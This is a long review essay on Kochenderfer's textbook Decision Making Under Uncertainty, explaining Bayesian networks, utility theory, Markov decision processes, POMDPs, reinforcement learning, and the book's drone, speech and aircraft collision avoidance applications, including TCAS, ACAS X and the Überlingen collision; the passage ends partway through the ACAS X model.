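# Mykel Kochenderfer's Decision Making Under Uncertainty: Theory and Application (2015)

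## The book, its approach and its treatment of probability and preference

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2015) is a textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer on how to design software that chooses or recommends actions when its information is imperfect and the results are uncertain. Air traffic is its recurring example. A system that warns pilots of other aircraft relies on noisy measurements, and both the other aircraft's next move and the pilots' response are uncertain. Wildfire management and medical diagnosis have the same structure. The book applies the same mathematics to all of them, using probability theory to describe what is likely, utility theory to describe what is desirable, and algorithms to compute an action from the two.

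Kochenderfer wrote the book over two years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center that works on national security problems. He was teaching a course on the subject when someone from the laboratory's book series invited him to write a volume. Researchers from the laboratory and the MIT campus gave guest lectures later in the course, and some of those lectures became chapters. The book therefore has two halves, with theory in chapters 2 to 7 and applications in chapters 8 to 12. Most of the eight contributors worked on the applications chapters, which cover video search, speech processing, aircraft collision avoidance, surveillance by teams of drones, and how to integrate automation with its human users.

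The book is introductory and requires some probability and calculus. It presents algorithms in pseudocode but contains no proofs, so readers who want to see why a few rules about preference imply a numerical utility have to follow the references. Kochenderfer recommends the first five chapters for undergraduate or graduate courses, and chapters 6 and 7 only for graduate students. The full text is available as a free PDF under a license that permits noncommercial sharing but not the sharing of altered versions.

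*Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), the successor by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, expands the six theory chapters to 26. It has chapters on policy gradients (improving a decision rule by following the slope of its expected performance), actor-critic methods (which train a decision rule alongside an estimate of how well it will do), learning by imitation, and checking a decision rule before use. Appendices cover neural networks and the programming language Julia. The new book drops the application chapters, so readers who want to see how a whole system is designed still need the 2015 book.

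Kochenderfer and Wheeler's *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019), a related book, came out before the successor. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), an interview with the university's institute for human-centered AI, Kochenderfer said validation deserved its own book and that he was writing it. That book is Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues' *Algorithms for Validation*, which covers methods for finding a system's failures, estimating their probability and monitoring the system while it runs. A free PDF was already available when a speaker at JuliaCon (2025), a conference for users of Julia, applied the book's methods to an aircraft collision avoidance problem. The bookseller's entry for MIT Press' *Algorithms for Validation* (2026) listed the 442-page hardback with a publication date of about 10 November 2026.

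### Five ways to design an agent

An agent is anything that observes its environment and acts on those observations. At time $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, the environment changes, and the cycle repeats. People, robots and software that only gives advice are all agents. In TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners, Kochenderfer treats the advisory software as the agent and the pilots and aircraft as part of the environment. Radar data show that pilots respond to the same advisory in quite different ways, so with the pilots in the environment, an instruction to climb is an action with an uncertain effect.

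There are several ways to get from observations to actions, and they differ in how much work they leave to the designer.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Where it runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit programming | A complete strategy | The designer must foresee every situation |
| Supervised learning | Examples of the right action in representative situations | Someone must already know the right action |
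| Optimization | A set of candidate strategies and a measure of performance | The search tests strategies in simulation but makes no other use of the model |
| Planning | A model of how the world responds to actions, and a measure of performance | A good model must exist |
| Reinforcement learning | A measure of performance | The agent must learn the world's behavior by acting in it |

Further down the table, the designer specifies less about what to do and more about what counts as doing well. The book concentrates on planning and reinforcement learning because the designer doesn't know the right action in the problems it covers. Nobody can list every combination of sensor error and pilot response in advance, which rules out a hand-written strategy. Learning from examples doesn't help much either, because supervised learners, as Kochenderfer judged in 2015, generally cannot outdo human designers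 in new situations. In 2022 he told Stanford HAI more broadly that people reason badly about low-probability events and about scenes where many things happen at once.

This argument is right up to a point, but planning changes the designer's work more than it reduces it. Someone still has to specify the model and the measure of performance, and an algorithm will optimize against a model even if it is wrong. Kochenderfer doesn't oversell the method, and he recommends programming a solution by hand when the problem is simple enough.

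### Probability and the silent satellite

The model comes first, and a model of an uncertain world needs a way to represent uncertainty. Kochenderfer treats probability as degree of belief. Suppose one can always say which of two statements is more plausible given some information, or that they are equally plausible, and suppose these comparisons are transitive. Then real numbers can represent them, and a few further assumptions force those numbers to obey the laws of probability. Among the consequences is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of evidence given a cause into the probability of the cause given the evidence:

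$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

One of the book's examples shows why the term $P(A)$ matters. A detector goes off 99.9% of the time when a chemical is present and 0.1% of the time when it is absent. The chemical is present in one case in a thousand. When the detector goes off, the probability that the chemical is present is only 0.5, because true alarms and false alarms are equally common.

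In the chapter's main example, a satellite has sent data reliably for months, and then the feed stops. The cause may be a battery failure ($B$) or a solar panel failure ($S$). Either can cause an electrical system failure ($E$), which can cause both a deviation from the satellite's trajectory ($D$) and a loss of communication ($C$). Each of the five variables is either true or false, so a table of every combination has $2^5 = 32$ rows. The probabilities sum to one, so only 31 of them need to be specified. For $n$ such variables the count is $2^n - 1$, which soon becomes impractically large.

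A Bayesian network avoids the full table. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, plus a small table for each variable given its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it). In the satellite network the arrows run from $B$ and $S$ to $E$, and from $E$ to $D$ and $C$. The joint probability is then a product of local terms:

$$P(b,s,e,d,c) = P(b)\,P(s)\,P(e \mid b,s)\,P(d \mid e)\,P(c \mid e)$$

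The battery and the solar panel need one number each. The electrical system needs four, one for each combination of its two parents' states. Its probability of failure is 0.10 if both are healthy, 0.95 if only the panel has failed, 0.97 if only the battery has, and 0.99 if both have. Trajectory deviation and communication loss need two numbers each, so the total is 10, compared with 31 for the full table. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. Thirty true-or-false variables with at most two parents each need at most 120 numbers, compared with more than a billion for the full table.

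The network needs only 10 numbers because each missing arrow represents an assumption of independence. For example, once an engineer knows that the electrical system has failed, the loss of communication gives no further information about the trajectory. If that is false of the real satellite, the network will give wrong answers no matter how carefully the engineer estimates the numbers. The structure also produces a pattern of reasoning that people find natural. Battery and panel failures are initially independent, but given an electrical failure, learning that the battery has failed makes a panel failure less likely, because the battery already explains the electrical failure.

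Inference is the step from evidence to the probability of a cause. Say the satellite has gone silent and a telescope shows it off course. To find the probability of a battery failure, one adds up the joint probability over everything unobserved:

$$P(b^1,d^1,c^1) = \sum_s \sum_e P(b^1)\,P(s)\,P(e \mid b^1,s)\,P(d^1 \mid e)\,P(c^1 \mid e)$$

Here the superscript 1 means "true". The same sum for a healthy battery gives a second number, and the answer is the first number divided by the total of the two. Each hidden variable can double the number of terms in the sum. Variable elimination is faster on many networks because it sums out one variable at a time. It multiplies the tables that mention $E$, sums over $E$ to leave a smaller table over $B$ and $S$, and then does the same for $S$. However, Kochenderfer shows how to encode any formula from 3SAT, a standard hard logic problem, as a network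 whose output can be true only if the formula has a solution. A fast exact method for all networks would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, which hardly anyone expects to be possible.

Large networks therefore require approximation, usually by random sampling. The simplest method draws complete scenarios from the network and keeps those that match the evidence. In the book's satellite example, only two of ten scenarios match, and one of those has a battery failure. The resulting estimate of 0.5 is based on too few samples to trust. Likelihood weighting uses every sample by fixing the observed variables at their observed values and weighting each scenario by how probable it makes those values. It still works poorly when the cause is rare. In the chemical example, 99.9% of the samples have no chemical, and the estimate stays at zero until a sample includes it. Gibbs sampling, which changes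 one unobserved variable at a time given all the others, settled near the right answer fastest in Kochenderfer's comparison on this example.

The numbers in the tables can come from data. If $m$ of $n$ recorded flights ended in a midair collision, the maximum likelihood estimate of the collision probability is $m/n$. With one week of records and no collisions, the estimate is zero, which is absurd. The Bayesian alternative starts with a distribution over the unknown probability and updates it with the data. If the initial distribution is uniform, the updated one is a beta distribution with parameters $m+1$ and $n-m+1$, whose mean is $(m+1)/(n+2)$. This mean is small after a week without collisions but never zero. With thousands of observations, the initial distribution hardly matters.

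One can also use data to choose which arrows to draw, by scoring each candidate network by its probability given the data and looking for the highest score. This score penalizes needless complexity without a separate rule. Kochenderfer generated data from a three-variable network with one weak link and four parameters. With fewer than about 5,000 samples, a network with no links scored better than the true one, because there was too little data to justify the extra parameter. A fully linked network never scored better than the true one. Ten variables allow $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ networks, too many to check one by one, so practical methods improve a network one arrow at a time and settle for a good network rather than the best. Data of this kind can't always determine which way an arrow points, because "A influences B" and "B influences A" imply the same independences. Choosing between them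 takes knowledge from outside the data.

Jason Thornton's chapter on surveillance video uses most of these methods. An operator describes a person, say a red shirt, black trousers and a backpack, and the software ranks images of people by how well they match. The hidden variables are the positions of the head, torso, legs and bag in the image and the mix of colors in each region. The model uses a mix because a "red shirt" in shadow is partly black. For each image, the algorithm looks for the hidden values that best explain the pixels and uses the resulting joint probability as the score. In a test area at an airport, the software detected 145 of the 150 people who passed, with a false detection about every 200 seconds. In five of 11 trial searches, it returned every true match before any false one. These results are encouraging, but the test was small. The searches were measured against random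 ranking, and the comparison with simple color matching rests on a few example searches.

Pedro Torres-Carrasquillo's chapter applies Bayes' rule to speech recognition. Given acoustic measurements $X$, the recognizer looks for the word sequence $W$ that maximizes $p(X \mid W)\,p(W)$, where $p(X \mid W)$ measures how well the words account for the sound and $p(W)$ measures how likely a speaker is to say them. Hidden Markov models supply $p(X \mid W)$. In these models an unseen state, here a stage in the pronunciation of a speech sound, changes step by step and produces a measurement at each step. A pronunciation dictionary links sounds to words, and counts of three-word sequences supply $p(W)$. Torres-Carrasquillo listed deep neural networks as an emerging alternative, and mainstream systems now use large networks trained end to end, from sound to text, in place of the separate acoustic, pronunciation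 and word-sequence models. The chapter remains useful as a worked example of Bayes' rule.

### From belief to choice

Choosing an action requires a scale for how bad each outcome is, as well as the probabilities. In another of Kochenderfer's examples, a radar target moves slowly and holds its heading, and the probability that it is a bird is 0.75 under the model. An air traffic system surely shouldn't delete the target from the display, because there is one chance in four that it is an aircraft. Leaving a few birds on the screen does little harm, while a missing aircraft could lead to a collision.

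Chapter 3 derives that scale from four constraints on preference, which go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. The constraints apply to both outcomes and lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each.

- **Completeness.** For any $A$ and $B$, the agent prefers $A$, prefers $B$, or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** An agent that ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$, and $B$ at least as high as $C$, ranks $A$ at least as high as $C$.
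- **Continuity.** If $C$ lies between $A$ and $B$ in preference, some lottery between $A$ and $B$ is exactly as good as $C$.
- **Independence.** If $A$ is better than $B$, then a chance of $A$ is better than the same chance of $B$, whatever happens the rest of the time.

If preferences meet these constraints, there is a function $U$ that gives better outcomes higher numbers, and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The rational action given an observation $o$ is then the one with the highest expected utility, where $s'$ ranges over the possible resulting states:

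$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a, o)\,U(s')$$

Everything later in the book is a way of computing this, or approximating it, for harder problems.

Utility values have to come from people. One procedure assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. An expert then considers a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise, and chooses the $p$ that makes the gamble exactly as good as some outcome in between. That outcome has utility $p$. Money is a poor substitute for utility because each extra dollar adds less as the amount grows. A person who maximized expected money would have no use for insurance.

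Kochenderfer reports a well-known difficulty in fitting a utility function to people's choices. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between a certain loss of 75 lives and an 80% chance of losing 100. Most took the gamble. When the students chose between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100, most preferred the first option. No utility function fits both answers, because the first requires $U(\text{lose 75}) < 0.8\,U(\text{lose 100})$ and the second requires the reverse. The second pair of options is the first pair with each probability of loss divided by ten, so the switch violates the independence constraint.

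One can conclude that the students made a mistake or that the independence constraint is too strict. Kochenderfer treats the constraints as a standard for building useful systems and sets human psychology aside. He doesn't argue for them at length, and in the interview with Stanford HAI he described them as properties "that we just accept." That seems a reasonable starting point for a machine, since a designer would struggle to defend software that reversed its choice in this way. But the utilities come from human experts, whose preferences break these constraints. Tversky and Kahneman also found that most people changed their choice when the same outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved. An elicited utility function can therefore depend on how the interviewer phrased the questions, and software that maximizes it perfectly will still reproduce the distortion.

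Human departures from the theory also matter when predicting the choices of other people in the environment. Game theory's usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the traveler's dilemma, two people separately name a value between \$2 and \$100 for identical lost suitcases. If the values differ, the lower claimant receives the lower value plus \$2 and the higher claimant receives the lower value minus \$2. The only equilibrium is for both to claim \$2, yet most people claim between \$97 and \$100. Kochenderfer prefers a model that fits this behavior far better, in which players look only a couple of steps ahead ("I think that you think") and make more errors when errors reduce their payoff only slightly.

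Expected utility also puts a price on finding out more. The value of information about a variable $O'$, given what one has already observed, is the expected utility of the best action after seeing $O'$ minus the expected utility of the best action now:

$$VOI(O' \mid o) = \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid o)\,EU^*(o, o') - EU^*(o)$$

The book's example is a disease that costs 10 units if untreated, with a treatment that costs 1 unit whether or not the patient is ill. Treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease passes 0.1. If the probability is 0.05, the best choice is not to treat, at an expected cost of 0.5. A perfect test would lead to treatment only in the 5% of cases with the disease, for an expected cost of 0.05, so the test is worth 0.45 and a doctor should order it if it costs less than that. A weaker test that could never raise the probability above 0.08 is worth nothing, even if it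 provides information about the patient, because no result would change the treatment. When several tests are available, a common rule is to order the one with the highest value net of its cost, look at the result, and repeat. This rule can miss the best plan because a test that is worthless alone may be valuable in combination with another. Finding the best plan requires treating the tests and the treatment as one sequence of decisions.

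## Choosing actions over time when the model or the state is uncertain

A good sequence of decisions is harder to find than a single good action, because each action affects both the immediate result and the choices that remain. The book's fourth chapter, *Sequential Problems*, models such sequences as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has five parts:

- a set of states $s$
- a set of actions $a$
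- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$
- a reward $R(s,a)$ for each state and action, which is negative if the action is costly
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The utility of a sequence of rewards is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting, earning 1 per step forever and earning 100 per step forever would both have infinite utility, so there would be no basis for choosing between them.

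The solution to an MDP is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. A policy can do better than a fixed list of actions. In one of Kochenderfer's examples, an agent moves up or down twice. Moving down first guarantees a reward of 20. Moving up first leads to one of two places with equal probability, and the next move earns 30 if it is right for that place and nothing otherwise. A fixed list that starts with "up" has an expected reward of 15, so an agent that must commit in advance should start with "down". An agent that can see where it lands should start with "up", because it can then always choose the move that earns 30.

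### Value iteration in two sweeps

Let $U^*(s)$ be the expected utility of starting in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$U^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,U^*(s') \Big]$$

The optimal value of a state, $U^*$, is the reward for the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Because this defines $U^*$ in terms of itself, value iteration starts with a guess, usually zero for every state, and repeatedly updates it by applying the definition to the current values. Each pass through the states is called a sweep.

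The book's crying-baby problem is small enough to solve by hand. At each step, a caregiver either feeds a baby or doesn't. The penalty is 5 for feeding and 10 for each step the baby is hungry. A fed baby isn't hungry at the next step. An unfed baby stays hungry if it already was, and otherwise becomes hungry with probability 0.1. In the book the caregiver can't observe hunger directly, but suppose for now that they can, and let $\gamma = 0.9$.

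The first sweep counts only immediate rewards. When the baby is hungry, the reward is $-15$ for feeding and $-10$ for not feeding, so the value is $-10$. When the baby isn't hungry, the rewards are $-5$ and $0$, so the value is $0$. Not feeding is best in both states because the benefit of feeding comes one step later.

The second sweep uses those values for the next step. For the hungry baby:

$$\text{feed: } -15 + 0.9 \times 0 = -15 \qquad \text{don't feed: } -10 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -19$$

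Feeding is now better for the hungry baby. If the baby isn't hungry, not feeding is still better, because it gives $0.9 \times (0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-10)) = -0.9$ and feeding gives $-5$.

| | Value if not hungry | Value if hungry | Best action if hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| After sweep 1 | 0 | −10 | Don't feed |
| After sweep 2 | −0.9 | −15 | Feed |
| At convergence | −12.4 | −26.1 | Feed |

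The policy is right after two sweeps, although the values take much longer to settle. Stopping once no value changes by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ in a sweep guarantees values within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. This threshold is $\varepsilon/9$ when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon/99$ when $\gamma = 0.99$, so problems that weight future rewards more heavily take more sweeps.

The discount factor can also change the policy. In the book's 10-by-10 grid, one cell is next to a reward of 3 and five steps from a reward of 10. The best policy from that cell is to head for the 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, but to take the 3 when $\gamma = 0.5$. A designer who chooses $\gamma$ only to make the computation converge faster therefore also changes the agent's objective.

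### Too many states to list

Each sweep of value iteration visits every state, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a continuous variable such as altitude has infinitely many values. An exact solution exists for continuous problems in which the next state is a linear function of the current one plus Gaussian noise and the rewards are quadratic. Most other large problems require approximation.

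One approach is to compute values only at the points of a grid and interpolate between them. In the book's two-dimensional example, a state lies between four grid points with values 3.9, 0.5, 1.8 and 2.2. Their weights, which are larger for closer points, are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so the estimate is 2.952. ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system in the book's main case study, uses this kind of interpolation. A cell in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, so each estimate in ten dimensions uses 1,024 points. Cutting the cells into multidimensional triangles reduces this to $d+1$ points, or 11, but Kochenderfer warns that the estimates can be worse for the same grid. Neither method stops the grid itself from growing exponentially with the number of dimensions.

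Another approach is to wait until the agent is in a particular state and search forward from there. The search covers only states that the agent could soon reach, but it must finish before the next decision. With three actions and ten possible next states for each, looking five steps ahead means examining $30^5$, or about 24 million, paths. Monte Carlo tree search simulates a sample of paths instead. At each state in the search tree it picks the action that maximizes

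$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is the total for all actions in that state. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how much this matters.

Another approach is to search over policies directly, without computing values. This works well when a few parameters describe the policy, even if there are many states. The cross-entropy method draws parameter settings from a distribution, simulates each one, and fits a new distribution to the best. In the book's one-parameter example, it draws 20 settings per round, keeps the top five, and finds the best setting by the fourth round. Hill climbing is simpler, but it can get stuck on a setting that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

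### Learning the model by acting

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities and rewards. When these are unknown, the agent needs reinforcement learning and must balance exploring to learn more with exploiting what it already knows.

The simplest version of the problem is choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose one machine has paid out on its only pull and another on four pulls out of five. The first has the higher raw success rate, 100% against 80%. But starting from a uniform distribution over each machine's odds, the Bayesian estimates are 2/3 and 5/7, so the second machine is the better choice for a final pull. With many pulls left, it may be worth trying the first machine again, because a good result could improve every later choice. One can compute the best strategy by treating the counts of wins and losses as the states of an MDP, but with ten machines and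 50 pulls there are more than $10^{17}$ combinations of counts.

In practice, designers often use simple rules. An agent might choose a random action 5% of the time and otherwise take the action that looks best, or it might favor actions whose value is still uncertain.

With several states, the agent can build a model from its experience. If it has tried action $a$ in state $s$ 20 times and reached $s'$ on five of them, it estimates $T(s' \mid s,a)$ as 0.25. It also averages the rewards it received for each state and action, solves the estimated MDP and continues acting. It still needs an exploration rule, because a few unlucky results could otherwise make it abandon a good action permanently.

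A Bayesian agent keeps a probability distribution over all possible models. The problem is then an MDP in which each state combines the physical state with the agent's current distribution over models. The optimal policy for this larger MDP balances exploring and exploiting without any extra rule, but it is usually infeasible to compute. Thompson sampling requires less computation. The agent draws one model at random from its distribution, acts as if that model were true, updates the distribution and repeats. Kochenderfer notes that this method tends to explore too much and that solving a new MDP at every step can take a lot of computation.

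Q-learning does without a model. It keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching $s'$, the agent updates it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

The term in large parentheses is the gap between what the agent experienced and what it expected, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves to close that gap. Suppose the old estimate is $-20$, the reward is $-10$, the best value at the next state is $-15$, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The value based on the new experience is $-10 + 0.9 \times (-15) = -23.5$, so the estimate moves to $-20.35$. Learning can be very slow when rewards are rare, because the first time an agent reaches a distant goal, only the last step gets credit. Eligibility traces speed up learning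 by passing some of the credit back to earlier steps.

### Three drones and a pessimistic guess

In chapter 11, Ure, Chowdhary and colleagues apply model-based learning to a team of drones that has to watch an area for hours. The drones start at a base, and at least one must stay in a communication area to relay messages between the base and the surveillance area. Each drone's state consists of its location, fuel and health. A drone with a failed sensor can't do surveillance, but it can still relay messages or return to base for repair. The team receives a small penalty for each drone missing from the surveillance area and a large one if the communication link is lost.

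The drones need to learn because nobody knows the failure rates in advance. In an earlier paper by the same MIT and Boeing team, *Distributed Multi-Agent Persistent Surveillance and Tracking With Health Management*, Redding, Toksoz and colleagues had pointed out that a policy computed from a wrong model will perform poorly on the real system. They therefore updated the model during the mission and solved the MDP again. They also noted that exploration in flight has limits, because a drone can learn from crashing that running out of fuel is bad, but crashes are expensive. Ure, Toksoz and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental demonstration of multi-agent learning and planning under uncertainty for persistent missions*, added a learning method that lets the failure rate depend on the drone's state.

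The main flight test used three quadrotors (drones with four rotors) and lasted three hours. A full battery lasted only 8 to 10 minutes, so three automated stations swapped and recharged batteries, making about 120 swaps in all. The Aerospace Controls Laboratory, the MIT group that ran the tests, gives the looser figure of more than 90 swaps for missions of this length. The planner started with a pessimistic guess of a 30% chance of sensor failure everywhere. By the end, it had learned these rates:

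| Location | High fuel | Low fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 |
| Communication area | 0.067 | 0.132 |
| Surveillance area | 0.123 | 0.351 |

The initial guess was close to the learned rate only for drones low on fuel in the surveillance area. In other cases it was more than twice the learned rate, so the first policy kept calling drones back for repairs they didn't need. As the estimates improved, the planner kept drones working longer, the average cost fell, and there were fewer battery swaps in the second half of the mission.

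This is a good demonstration of learning and planning working together on real hardware, but it was a single flight. Ure, Chowdhary and colleagues don't give true failure rates to compare with the learned ones, or results for a planner that kept the 30% guess throughout. In a shorter flight test of about 50 minutes, with a uniform failure rate of 5%, they did compare a planner that had to learn the rate with one that knew it. Costs built up more slowly as the learned estimate improved.

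The team also had to simplify the planning problem. With ten fuel levels, for example, one drone would have 90 possible states and three drones together would have 729,000. In the factored approximation, each drone tracks its own state fully but only the location and direction of each teammate. The group aggregate approximation is coarser, tracking only whether any teammate is in the communication area, how many are in the surveillance area, and how many of those are healthy.

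The team measured how much performance these shortcuts lose in 30 simulations, separate from the flights, each with nine rounds of learning and planning. The factored planner came within 5% to 7% of the central planner, which considers every drone's full state at once. The group aggregate planner came within about 2% to 3% of the factored one. The shortcuts greatly reduce computation with little loss in performance, at least for a mission this simple.

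### Acting on a belief

The drones' planner knows each drone's location, fuel and health. Often an agent gets only noisy evidence of the state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with an observation model added: $O(o \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$. The agent keeps a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each state, and its policy assigns actions to beliefs. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

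$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

In the crying-baby problem as the book presents it, the caregiver can hear crying but can't see hunger. A hungry baby cries with probability 0.8 and a baby that isn't hungry cries with probability 0.1. Suppose the caregiver starts with a belief of 0.5 that the baby is hungry, doesn't feed it, and then hears crying. Before taking the crying into account, the probability of hunger has risen to $0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. Bayes' rule then gives:

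$$b'(\text{hungry}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.55}{0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.45} = \frac{0.44}{0.485} \approx 0.907$$

The probability that a crying baby is hungry depends on what happened earlier. If the caregiver feeds the baby, hears nothing for two steps and then hears crying, that probability is only 0.54. The belief contains all the relevant information from the history, so the agent doesn't need to remember the history itself.

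A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, but ordinary value iteration won't work because there are infinitely many beliefs. An algorithm can instead compare conditional plans, which specify an action for every sequence of observations. Even with two actions and two observations, there are $2^{63}$ six-step plans, or about nine billion billion. Each plan's expected utility is a linear function of the belief, so the algorithm can discard plans that aren't best for any belief. In the baby problem, the resulting rule is to feed the baby when the probability of hunger exceeds 0.282. Discarding plans doesn't make POMDPs tractable in general. Finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists suspect they are even harder than 3SAT, and no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon POMDP exactly.

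QMDP is a simple approximation. It first solves the problem as if the state were visible, which gives a value for every state and action, and then averages those values over the current belief:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The error comes from the maximum inside the sum, which lets the agent choose the best next action for each state separately, as if all uncertainty would vanish after one step. QMDP therefore never underestimates the value of a belief. When the caregiver is certain that the baby isn't hungry, QMDP gives a value of $-12.4$, while the best achievable value is about $-16.3$. Waiting looks better than it is, so the threshold for feeding rises from a hunger probability of 0.282 to about 0.337. Both thresholds lead to the same actions here, because once the caregiver has fed the baby, a cry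 raises the probability of hunger to at least 0.47 and silence keeps it near 0.03.

The error matters more when an agent can give up some reward to get information. *Crying Baby*, a later online version of the problem, lets the caregiver sing. Singing reduces the reward by 0.5 and has the same effect on hunger as doing nothing, but it makes crying a better signal: a hungry baby cries with probability 0.9 and a baby that isn't hungry never does. QMDP can never choose to sing, because it values singing 0.5 less than doing nothing in every state. The optimal infinite-horizon policy doesn't include singing either, although singing is optimal in some versions with a fixed number of steps. Kochenderfer's own example of an action that gathers information is a driver's glance over the shoulder before changing lanes, which could be disastrous to omit. QMDP works very well when the choice of action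 has little effect on how much the agent will learn, and ACAS X uses it. Other methods account for future observations but require more computation, for example by optimizing plans for a selected set of beliefs or by searching forward from the current one.

In chapter 7, Christopher Amato uses decentralized POMDPs to model agents that share a goal but not their observations. The team receives one reward, but each agent acts only on what it has observed itself. In *Multi-Caregiver Crying Baby*, two caregivers look after one baby and either can feed it, so each has to consider what the other may have heard and may be about to do. An agent generally can't summarize what it knows as a belief about the baby alone, and it may need to remember its whole history to act optimally. The worst cases may take doubly exponential time to solve, even with a fixed number of steps. Most methods compute all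 the agents' policies together in advance, and each agent then carries out its own. If the agents could share every observation instantly and without any penalty to the reward, they could act as a single agent with an ordinary POMDP.

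## How the book turns aircraft collision avoidance into a decision problem

Chapter 10, *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance*, applies these methods to encounters between converging aircraft, which last less than a minute. The sensors are noisy, and once a second a computer has to decide whether to tell a pilot to climb or descend, or give no instruction. TCAS makes that decision with rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X, its intended successor, uses a table of values that a computer works out before the flight.

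### How TCAS decides

TCAS sends a radio query to another aircraft's transponder to measure its distance, and the reply usually includes its altitude. The software then extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. If both numbers are small, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction about vertical speed, 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. It never advises a turn, because its bearing measurements are too inaccurate to choose between left and right.

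*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how the software picks an advisory. The software projects one climb and one descent, assuming the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter g. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, and then the weakest advisory in that direction that gives enough. In one example, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute and needs 400 feet of separation, and slowing the descent to 500 feet per minute is enough. If the other aircraft (the intruder) were 100 feet higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 feet higher, the advisory would be "climb". Many other rules compensate for sensor noise and determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory.

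Kochenderfer objects that this design relies on a deterministic model, which predicts a single future for each option. The chapter's example is the collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian passenger jet to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS told the same crew to climb and the crew of a DHL cargo jet to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 35 seconds later, killing all 71 people on board.

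Reversing both advisories would probably have prevented the collision. Kuchar and Drumm explain why the system didn't reverse them. Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address, the Russian jet, could start a reversal. Its software kept projecting the advised climb, which would have cleared the other aircraft, so a reversal didn't appear necessary until the last few seconds. Giving the DHL jet priority probably wouldn't have helped, because another rule blocked reversals when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as these two were throughout.

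Engineers later developed a rule change for this situation, so Überlingen alone doesn't show that a rule-based system is beyond repair. Records of how pilots respond are stronger evidence for Kochenderfer's argument. In eight months of monitoring around Boston, Kuchar and Drumm found that only 13% of responses to climb advisories were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. Another 63% were in the right direction but slower or weaker, and 24% were in the opposite direction, in some cases probably because the pilot could see the other aircraft. A projection that is wrong for most pilots needs many corrective rules, and those rules are slow to change. TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational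 Performance*).

### Six variables, 16 actions and a slow pilot

The chapter describes an early ACAS X prototype for large aircraft. It models an encounter as a POMDP with six state variables:

- $h$, the intruder's altitude relative to one's own aircraft
- $\dot h_0$, one's own vertical rate
- $\dot h_1$, the intruder's vertical rate
- $\tau$, the time until the aircraft could collide
- $s_{adv}$, the current advisory
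- $s_{res}$, whether the pilot is responding to it

The list omits headings and horizontal speeds. A vertical advisory can't control them, so the model reduces the horizontal situation to $\tau$, which falls by one each second. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025), a review Kochenderfer co-wrote, notes that this keeps the number of states small enough for computation.

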